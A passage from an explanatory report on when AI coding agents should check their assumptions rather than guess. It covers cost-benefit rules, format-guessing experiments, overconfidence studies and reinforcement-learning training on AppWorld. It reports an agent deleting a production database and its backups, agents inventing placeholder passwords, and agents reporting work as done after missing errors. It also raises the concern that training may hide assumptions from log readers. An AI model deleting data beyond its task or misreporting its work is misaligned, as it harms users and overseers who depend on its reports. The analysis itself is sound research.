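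The publicity an incident gets depends on much besides the agent's behaviour. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, while antjanlaban's request for help after the same kind of deletion received one reply. Correct guesses do not appear in any record of incidents, and the PocketOS agent may have made several that day.

Incident records can contain errors even for a well-known case. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Railway had by then recovered the data or was about to, and the 30 hours were how long Crane had waited for an answer on recovery when he wrote his post. The summary also attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", but Crane's post offers no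 evidence for this. Anyone who used the summary to count incidents by cause would classify this one as a misread request. By contrast, AI Incident Database's *Cursor* marks the main claims as reported and notes the recovery.

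## Unknown file formats: when checking is worth its cost

Looking up the PocketOS volume would have taken seconds and might have saved a production database. Most guesses put much less at risk, and an agent that checked every detail before acting would be slow and expensive. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong guess would do.

### The case for guessing

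Reading can account for most of the tokens a coding agent uses. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 76.1% of its tokens on inspecting files and directories. *Read Less, Solve More* (2026) notes that text from one read can stay in the context for many later model calls, although caching lowers the cost of processing it again. In some of its experiments, agents that read everything used up to 17.3 times as many tokens as agents that read selectively, and scored no better.

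Extra checking can also accompany worse results. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of seven models made redundant tool calls and did worse. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that more expensive coding runs were less accurate and viewed the same files more often, though harder tasks could explain both.

Many guesses are right, as when DeepSeek V3.1 correctly assumed the spelling of a region in three KAMI runs. If a wrong guess causes an error, the agent can check then, so it reads the data only when it needs to.

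### A rule for when to look

Let $q$ be the probability that the guess is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong guesses that fail loudly, $R$ the cost of recovering from a loud failure, $S$ the loss from a silent one, and $c$ the cost of a look that settles the matter. A look costs $c$ whether or not the guess would have been right. The agent should therefore look when

$$q\,\big(rR + (1-r)S\big) > c.$$

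Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to checking a file's format and a loss of 200 to a silent failure. Recovering from a visible error has a loss of 2, which covers the failed call and the check that the agent skipped.

| What the agent believes | Expected cost of guessing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of guesses are wrong, and all of those fail loudly | 0.20 | Guess |
| 10% are wrong, and 5% of those fail silently | 1.19 | Look |
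| 2% are wrong, and 5% of those fail silently | 0.24 | Guess |
| 10% are wrong, but a silent failure costs no more than a loud one | 0.20 | Guess |

If the second row describes the real situation, an agent whose beliefs match either of the last two rows will guess when it should look. It may be overconfident because it underestimates $q$ or because it neglects $S$, and the action alone doesn't show which. An agent that hasn't noticed it is making an assumption acts as if $q$ were zero.

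The rule is an instance of the value of information, an idea that *ToolGate* (2026) credits to a 1966 paper by Howard. Information is valuable only if it can change a decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, make this precise for an agent that will take action $a$ whatever it sees. With $L(a)$ for the loss from that action and $o$ for the result of the look,

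$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\,\mathbb{E}[L(a) \mid o]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[L(a)].$$

On average, looking doesn't change the expected loss of an action the agent will take whatever it finds, so the agent incurs $c$ with no benefit. Some of the earlier agents in the reservation tests were in this position when they cited the count of two and cancelled the first booking anyway.

### Errors that agents miss, and recoveries that cost more

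An error message helps only if the agent responds to it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection.

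The $r$ in the rule should therefore be the share of wrong guesses that the agent notices. Suppose every wrong guess in the example returned an error, but the agent missed 8.7% of the errors and each miss cost 200. Guessing would then cost 1.92, and the agent should look. A cost of 200 per miss is pessimistic because a rejected call often changes nothing, but an agent that misses the error may still report the work as done.

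A wrong guess wastes little if the agent checks after the first error, but it can also waste much more than one call if the agent guesses again. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) removed a code-reading tool from an agent that used Qwen3-32B. On the 60 of 500 tasks that the agent could no longer solve, it used 3.34 times as many tokens, and its text replacements rose from 314 to 2,456. These were the tasks where the removal did the most damage, so the average effect was smaller. Still, Granite 4 Small behaved similarly when it kept guessing column names until it ran out of rounds.

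The interface can matter more than the agent's judgement. With the values above, checking first is worthwhile when the probability $q$ of a wrong guess exceeds 50% if wrong edits always fail with an error, but only 0.5% if they always fail silently. Althoubi's exact quotations come close to the first case and the line numbers to the second. In the multi-agent tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), about three quarters of failures were silent, but these included ordinary factual mistakes, so the figure is only a rough guide to how guesses fail.

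### A CSV file in one of twelve formats

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether agents weigh these costs when reading a data file. The agent gets the name of a CSV file and a question about its contents, such as what the lowest salary is. It does not know whether commas, semicolons or tabs separate the values, whether quotation marks are double or single, or whether to skip a row at the top. That makes 12 possible formats, and only the correct one gives the right answer.

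The agent can take three kinds of action:

- A unit test reveals one of the three attributes and is always right.
- A code run tries to read the file with the format the agent believes in, and returns the output or the error.
- An answer ends the task.

A correct answer after $U$ unit tests and $C$ code runs earns a reward of $d_u^U d_c^C$, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The discounts $d_u$ and $d_c$ are at most 1, so each test or run can only reduce the reward. Ding and colleagues drew $d_u$ between 0.5 and 1 and set $d_c = d_u^{\rho}$, with $\rho$ equal to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. One code run therefore reduced the reward by the same factor as $\rho$ unit tests.

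The filename can hint at the format. For example, `_eu` in the name makes semicolons more likely. Ding and colleagues trained a very small language model on 1,400 examples to turn a filename into probabilities for each format attribute. Its top choice was right 67% of the time, which was close to the maximum possible because they had generated the formats at random from such probabilities. In their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, the agent receives these probabilities in its prompt and decides how to use them.

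One published example shows why the right choice depends on the costs. For a file called `must_eu.csv`, the estimated probabilities were 85% for semicolons, 59% for double quotation marks and 61% for no skipped row. If these are independent, the most likely format is right only 30% of the time. The table gives the expected reward of four plans with $d_u = 0.77$, assuming that the agent notices every failed attempt, then tests whatever it has not yet tested and runs the code once more.

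| Plan | Code run costs half a test | Code run costs four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code at once | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Test the quotation mark, then run the code | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Test the quotation mark and the skipped row, then run the code | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Test all three, then run the code | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The agent should test the two doubtful attributes and guess the separator when code runs use a lot of resources, but it loses little by skipping all the tests when runs use few.

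### Agents that checked too much

Ding and colleagues compared four agents, all based on Qwen3-8B, on 300 test files at each of the four cost settings. Two of the agents had additional reinforcement learning with the discounted reward.

| Agent | Unit tests | Code runs | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompt with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
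| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, neither agent ever ran code before its first unit test, even when a code run cost half as much as a test. These agents checked too much, whereas the AppWorld and database agents checked too little. The prompt probably explains part of the difference, because it states that the format may not be fully known and lists a reliable test for each attribute. The agent therefore does not have to discover that it is making an assumption.

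The gain from adding probabilities to training was small, and it was statistically significant when a code run counted as half a test or one test, but not when it counted as two or four. A fixed policy of running code first, using the same probabilities, did about as well as the trained agent except when a code run counted as four tests. The agent's advantage is that it does reasonably well at all four settings.

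The trained agent's choices were also not always sensible. For `must_eu.csv`, it discussed the probabilities and costs at length, then tested the quotation mark and the separator, even though the separator was the attribute it had the least reason to doubt. In another example, the trained agent without probabilities began with the same two tests.

Ding and colleagues also gave the agent worse estimates of $q$. When they swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong options and raised the wrong ones to 95%, the average reward fell to 0.203, less than the untrained agent earned without any probabilities. With uniform probabilities, which carry no information, the average reward was 0.251.

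Qwen3-8B could do the necessary reasoning when it had the probabilities. In a simpler game, the agent had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each check reduced the prize. When the model knew the probabilities, it followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games if it could reason before acting and in 20% if it could not.

The file task favours guessing because most wrong formats cause an error or visibly garbled columns, and an agent can lose at most the reward for one file. Checking the format also takes more steps than in ordinary work, where printing the first few lines would usually show all three attributes at once. The prompt forbids printing the whole file but not a few lines of it, and Ding and colleagues do not report whether any agent tried printing a few lines.

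### The same guess with different stakes

Wang and colleagues vary the loss from a wrong action, which the file task keeps almost constant. In their example, an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases.

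Their analysis also covers checks that can be wrong. Suppose the remembered address is wrong with probability $p = 0.1$ and a check gives the right result with probability $v = 0.9$. After a check that confirms the address, the probability that it is wrong is

$$p^{+} = \frac{p(1-v)}{(1-p)v + p(1-v)} = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 0.012 .$$

If a check costs 1 and declining to ship costs 10, the agent should ship without checking when a wrong delivery would cost less than about 31. Between 31 and 720, it should check first. Above 720, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address would leave too much risk to justify the check.

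Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a gate that examines an agent's actions before they run, and tested it on simulated tools with deliberately outdated memories. Its rate of harmful decisions at the gate was 0%, compared with 24% for a policy that made every available check and 64% for an adapted version of Calibrate-Then-Act. AMV-Guard spent 38% less on checks than the policy that made every check, but it let only 44% of actions proceed, compared with 63% for that policy. Its rate on a broader measure of harm was still 7%. The comparison is weak evidence about Calibrate-Then-Act itself, which was designed for a different problem.

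Agents may need explicit permission to decline to answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents were warned that a tool result was suspect, and many mentioned the warning, yet 70.1% of their answers were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The prompt had no effect without the warning.

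### How well agents estimate their chances

An agent can apply the cost rule only if it has a usable estimate of $q$. Its estimates are calibrated if events it assigns probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error, as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Agents tend to be too optimistic about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each model to review code changes that the same model had written for 100 difficult programming tasks.

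| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

GPT-5.2-Codex thus estimated the chance of failure at 27% when it was 65%, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. In the earlier example, the same relative error would turn a true $q$ of 10% into about 4%, and the agent would guess when it should look. Asking the models to search for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates of success about equally for good and bad changes, so it got no better at telling them apart.

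The problem persists in newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on terminal tasks before acting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. However, these studies measure confidence in a whole task, and an agent that misjudges its programming ability could still judge correctly whether a file uses semicolons.

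Two experiments give different answers on whether $q$ or $S$ is the weak point. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, which made the decisions worse. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave one point for a right answer and none for declining, and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

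The findings are compatible because the stakes were the same in every contract. Models may decide sensibly when success and failure count equally but still fail to adjust when failure becomes much worse. That would be especially dangerous for write actions, where $S$ can range from a misspelled message to a deleted database. However, the penalty experiment used exam questions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that can look something up.

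Better estimates also might not change what an agent does, because its actions may not depend on the probabilities it states. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence about unpredictable outcomes made models commit to an answer 48 percentage points more often, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that models in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them.

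Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched the outcome of its run. Its calibration error on ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Deciding whether to check requires something closer to the second skill, since the agent has to identify which of its guesses are doubtful.

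### Actions that require a look whatever the odds

The look-or-ask standard of Zhao and colleagues does not use $q$, but the cost rule almost always leads to the same decision when an action is irreversible and a cheap read is available. If a lookup costs one cent and the database is worth $100,000, the agent should look unless the chance of deleting the wrong volume is below one in ten million.

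The cost rule and the standard differ more when only the user can settle the question, because a question is a greater burden than a read. For example, if 22 pairs among the shop's 10,000 customers match on name and zip code, as estimated earlier, the lookup would return the wrong person for one customer in each pair, which makes $q$ about 0.22%. Under the cost rule, the agent should ask for a street address only if a mistake would be more than about 450 times as bad as asking, while the standard requires it to ask every customer.

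Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same approach to such questions, weighing their expected benefit against the user's effort. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines. But adding up effort and losses does not show who bears them. In the shop, one customer saves a few seconds, while another, who never agreed to the risk, may lose an order.

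The two views also differ on actions the user can undo. The cost rule allows an agent to act on a doubtful claim without mentioning the doubt if a mistake would be easy to repair, whereas the standard requires the agent to disclose it.

The strongest practical argument for a fixed requirement is that agents estimate $q$ badly and may ignore $S$. Developers can still use the cost rule to decide where to impose one, using failure rates from logs instead of the agent's estimates. In the earlier example, a required look costs 1 per action and saves 1.19 if 5% of wrong guesses are silent, but only 0.20 if all are loud. A rule that agents must read a file before editing it therefore makes more sense for edits by line number than by exact quotation.

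Better tools can make the choice unnecessary. With the street check, about 9,950 of the shop's 10,000 customers would never have to give an address.

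## Reinforcement learning on AppWorld: training an agent to assume less

The street check, the read-before-edit rule and ACCORD's grounding agent leave the model unchanged, but training can change how often a model looks things up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on AppWorld tasks and rewarded it for the final state of the apps. The reward did not depend on whether the agent had read anything, yet the trained agent consulted documentation more often and wrote about its assumptions less often.

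### How a score reaches the decision to read

The team, which worked at Apple, named its algorithm LOOP. It is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning, and works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task $K$ times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. After each attempt, AppWorld's tests check the apps' data. The reward $R_k$ is the share of tests that attempt $k$ passed.
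3. LOOP subtracts the average reward of the other attempts, which gives the attempt's advantage:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j .$$

4. If the advantage is positive, LOOP makes every token that the model wrote in that attempt more likely in the same context. If it is negative, LOOP makes them less likely.

PPO limits how far each update can go. With $\rho$ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ for a small margin, LOOP maximises

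$$\min\big(\rho A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_k\big),$$

so it gains nothing by pushing a token's probability far beyond the margin. PPO normally also trains a second network to predict rewards. LOOP does without one because the other attempts show what reward to expect.

In the following invented example, an agent attempts the same task four times. In two attempts it reads an API's documentation before calling the API, and in the other two it guesses the arguments.

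| Attempt | Before the call | Share of tests passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the documentation | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| 2 | Reads the documentation | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Guesses wrongly | 0.25 | −0.67 |
| 4 | Guesses correctly | 1.00 | +0.33 |

LOOP does not know which step earned the reward, so it gives the lucky guess in attempt 4 as much credit as the read in attempt 1. Over many attempts the luck averages out. Suppose the agent looks first in a share $x$ of its attempts, with an average reward of $\mu_L$ when it looks and $\mu_G$ when it guesses. The expected advantages are then

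$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{look}] = (1-x)(\mu_L - \mu_G), \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{guess}] = -x(\mu_L - \mu_G).$$

Training therefore favours looking only to the extent that attempts in which the agent looks score higher than those in which it guesses. If guesses are nearly always right, $\mu_L - \mu_G$ is close to zero and the agent has little incentive to look more often. If the agent never looks, it has no attempts from which to learn that looking helps.

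### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar apps

The table gives percentages for the model before and after training, with an agent based on OpenAI's much larger o1 for comparison.

| Agent | TGC, test-normal | SGC, test-normal | TGC, test-challenge | SGC, test-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 39.2 | 18.6 | 21.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained with LOOP | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |
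| OpenAI o1 | 61.9 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 19.4 |

The trained model's scores come from the team's best training run, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. The gain on test-challenge is the more informative one, because the model could not have memorised the APIs of that test's unfamiliar apps during training. It must have learned something that carries over to new apps, and reading the documentation is an obvious candidate.

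The model also became more consistent. Before training, 47% of the test-normal tasks it solved belonged to scenarios in which it solved all three variants ($18.6/39.2$), and afterwards 75% did. This could be because the agent relied less on luck, but any agent that became better at the tasks would show the same pattern.

### Counting what the agent did differently

The Apple researchers compared the model's behaviour before and after training, which Roig did not do for DeepSeek V3.1.

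| Behaviour | What the researchers counted | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting documentation | Lookups of API documentation | Up by a factor of about 1.6 |
| Running steps without reading results | Several blocks of code in one turn | Down by a factor of about 6 |
| Inventing placeholder values | The word "dummy" | Down by a factor of about 6 |
| Stating assumptions | Words beginning with "assum" | Down by a factor of about 30 |

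The count of code blocks is the best evidence that the agent assumed less, because it measures what the agent did rather than how it worded things. When the untrained model wrote several blocks in one turn, it wrote the later ones before seeing the results of the earlier ones, so any value they used from those results was a guess. But the count doesn't capture guesses within a single block. The film-note program guesses in this way, yet it would count as careful behaviour because it is a single block.

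More documentation lookups are also good evidence that the agent assumes less, but only about the APIs. AppWorld's documentation shows which APIs exist and what arguments they take, so an agent that reads it doesn't have to guess field names. The documentation doesn't show how a particular user laid out a note.

"Dummy" typically marks a value, such as a password, that the model made up to complete a call. The untrained model could have looked up the real password. A model can also invent a password without calling it a dummy, so this count and the count of "assum" words depend on the model's word choice.

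### Fewer stated assumptions, or fewer assumptions

On AppWorld's development tasks, which are separate from the training tasks, the average number of words beginning with "assum" fell from 0.68 to 0.024 per run. This is the largest change of the four and the hardest to interpret. An agent that writes "assuming the note has one title per line" has at least identified its guess. If training removed only such statements, the agent would make the same mistakes with less warning for anyone reading its log.

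Let $W$ be the number of these words per run, $N$ the number of assumptions the agent makes, and $s$ the number of such words it writes per assumption, so that $W = sN$. Then

$$\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}} = \frac{W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{before}}} \cdot \frac{s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{after}}} \approx 0.035 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{after}}} .$$

If training did not change $s$, the probability that the agent mentions an assumption it makes, then the agent makes 96% fewer assumptions than before. If training made the agent ten times less likely to mention one, the reduction is 65%, and if it made the agent 28 times less likely, there is no reduction. Nobody measured $s$, and it could easily have changed, since the reward depends on the apps' data and not on how the model words its reasoning.

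Two findings cast doubt on the 30-fold figure as a measure of assumptions. First, the same count fell only from 1.94 to 1.54 on the training tasks. The trained model used these words 64 times as often on those tasks as on the other set, which is hard to explain if the count tracks a general habit. A few runs that repeat the words many times might explain the difference. Second, in a failed run that the researchers published, the trained agent relied on an assumption it never stated.

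Training probably still reduced the agent's unverified assumptions, because the agent also read more documentation, waited for results more often and solved more tasks. The size of the reduction is unknown. Measuring it would require checking, for each write in runs from before and after training, whether an earlier observation supported the values used. The labels that Jiang and colleagues applied to failed runs could be used for this if the labeller did not know which runs came from the trained model.

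### Where the habit may come from

Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents rely on expectations "likely shaped by training on similar instructions". Under this explanation, a model that has seen thousands of playlists, order tables and address books can predict what the next one will look like, and it acts on that prediction without checking. Jiang and colleagues trained no models to test this hypothesis.

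This explanation fits Qwen3-14B's far better results on KAMI tables with conventional names. Qwen2.5-32B also made its guesses before any training on AppWorld. "Dummy" passwords probably come from the same source, because example code is full of them.

A different hypothesis is that the reward causes these assumptions. If training scores only the outcome, a correct guess gets the same reward as a careful read, and the agent may learn to guess. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted mathematics and programming answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by whether the reasoning and the result were each correct. Lucky guesses received rewards comparable to those of sound solutions. That is true almost by definition when the reward depends only on the result. But the researchers also tested two models designed to grade the reasoning itself, and those grades followed the correctness of the answer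 much more closely than the quality of the reasoning.

That experiment shows that outcome rewards can reward lucky guesses, but not that agents trained on them guess more. LOOP is evidence against the strong form of that claim, since it scored only outcomes and its agent read more. The formula above suggests that whether an agent learns to guess or to look depends on the training environment. In AppWorld, guesses about an invented person's data often fail, so looking earns more reward. In an environment full of conventional names, the same algorithm would do little to reinforce looking. A direct test would be to train one model on two versions of an environment, one with ordinary names and one with unusual names, and count how often each trained agent looks before it acts.

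An agent may also fail to learn to look because it makes poor use of what it finds. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) separates an agent's skill at choosing what to find out from its skill at updating its beliefs with the result. If an agent is bad at updating, its reads do not raise its score, so $\mu_L$ is no higher than $\mu_G$ and training does not encourage more reads. This could matter on AppWorld, where overlooked information was almost as common as missing information in GPT-5-mini's failures.

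### One lucky success among many failures

Averaging out luck takes many attempts, and training runs often have few. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences for a common method similar to LOOP, except that it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in $n$ succeeds and the rest score zero, the success has an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure has $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With eight attempts, these are 2.65 and −0.38. If the success came from a guess, the update strongly reinforces the guess.

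An update is possible only if a group contains both successes and failures. For a task that the agent solves with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$P_{\mathrm{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.05$, 34% of groups of eight are usable, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Larger groups are also less likely to depend on a single successful attempt. Among usable groups, 83% of those with eight attempts contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of those with 32.

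The Apple researchers had left the hardest tasks out of training because including them seemed to do harm. Pu and colleagues kept these tasks, arguing that they only need more attempts. They also rewarded an attempt only if it passed every test, so a run that guessed wrongly could not earn partial credit. Their agent, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, reached a TGC of 86.9% on test-normal and 67.6% on test-challenge, against 71.3% and 45.7% for LOOP. It also had a newer base model and a larger budget of steps at test time, so the training method does not account for all of the improvement. Still, the agent reached these scores without any reward for checking the environment. The scores do not show whether it checks more than before or has become better at guessing.

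### Rewards that single out guesses

The most direct way to discourage guessing is to give it no reward, even when the guess is right. *StateAlign* (2026) does this with short exercises that begin from a known state, in which the agent lacks a fact that either only the user has or a tool can fetch. If the agent attempts the main action before obtaining the fact, the exercise ends with a reward of zero. In the formula for LOOP, this sets $\mu_G$ to zero. Looking then earns more on average than guessing, however often the guess would have been right, provided the agent can complete the task afterwards.

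The reward also favours early completion and penalises extra calls, which keeps the agent from reading everything. Other exercises start in a state where the agent should stop or the task is impossible, so an agent that always asks or fetches will fail them.

This design needs someone to decide in advance which facts an action requires. Jiang and colleagues' action-ready condition has the same difficulty. The design also relies on recorded results, which the agent receives only if its call has the expected function name and arguments, so a sensible attempt to read the same information with a different call may return nothing.

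*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs no such list. It subtracts a fixed penalty whenever an action returns an observation the agent has already seen in that run. In ALFWorld, every command that fails returns "Nothing happens", so the method penalizes every failure after the first, whatever the command. The paper argues that this teaches the agent to avoid all actions whose preconditions do not hold, assuming that every failed action returns the same observation and none changes the environment.

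Both assumptions are reasonable in ALFWorld, but elsewhere they limit what the penalty can do. An action that fails silently but returns a new "message sent" incurs no penalty. Rereading an unchanged file returns the same text and is penalized, although a coding agent may need to reread it to check that its line numbers are still correct.

Other rewards can discourage looking by accident. *EnvFactory* (2026) scores an agent on how well its calls match a reference solution and on the final state of the database, then subtracts a penalty for long sequences of calls. If a look costs $\lambda$ in reward, its expected advantage falls to

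$$(1-x)(\mu_L - \mu_G - \lambda),$$

which is negative whenever the look raises the average score by less than $\lambda$. Training would then teach the agent to skip it. A reference solution that includes the read offsets this, since the agent earns credit for the match.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some such reads, because it penalizes the agent only for exceeding a call budget that grows with the task. A task with four reference calls, for example, allows six. But in examples where the right response is to call no tool, the agent earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. An agent that searched the records before concluding that it could not help would therefore score 0, the same as one that acted wrongly.

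Training can also reward each step separately, so that a lucky guess isn't credited with the success of the whole run. *FaithMed* (2026), on medical reasoning, scores every search or answer against a rubric and compares it with other steps taken when the model had similar evidence. In the film note example, this would compare reading the note with sending the message straight away, when the agent has found the note but not yet read it. It would work only if the judge scored reading the note higher even when the guessed message turned out to be correct.
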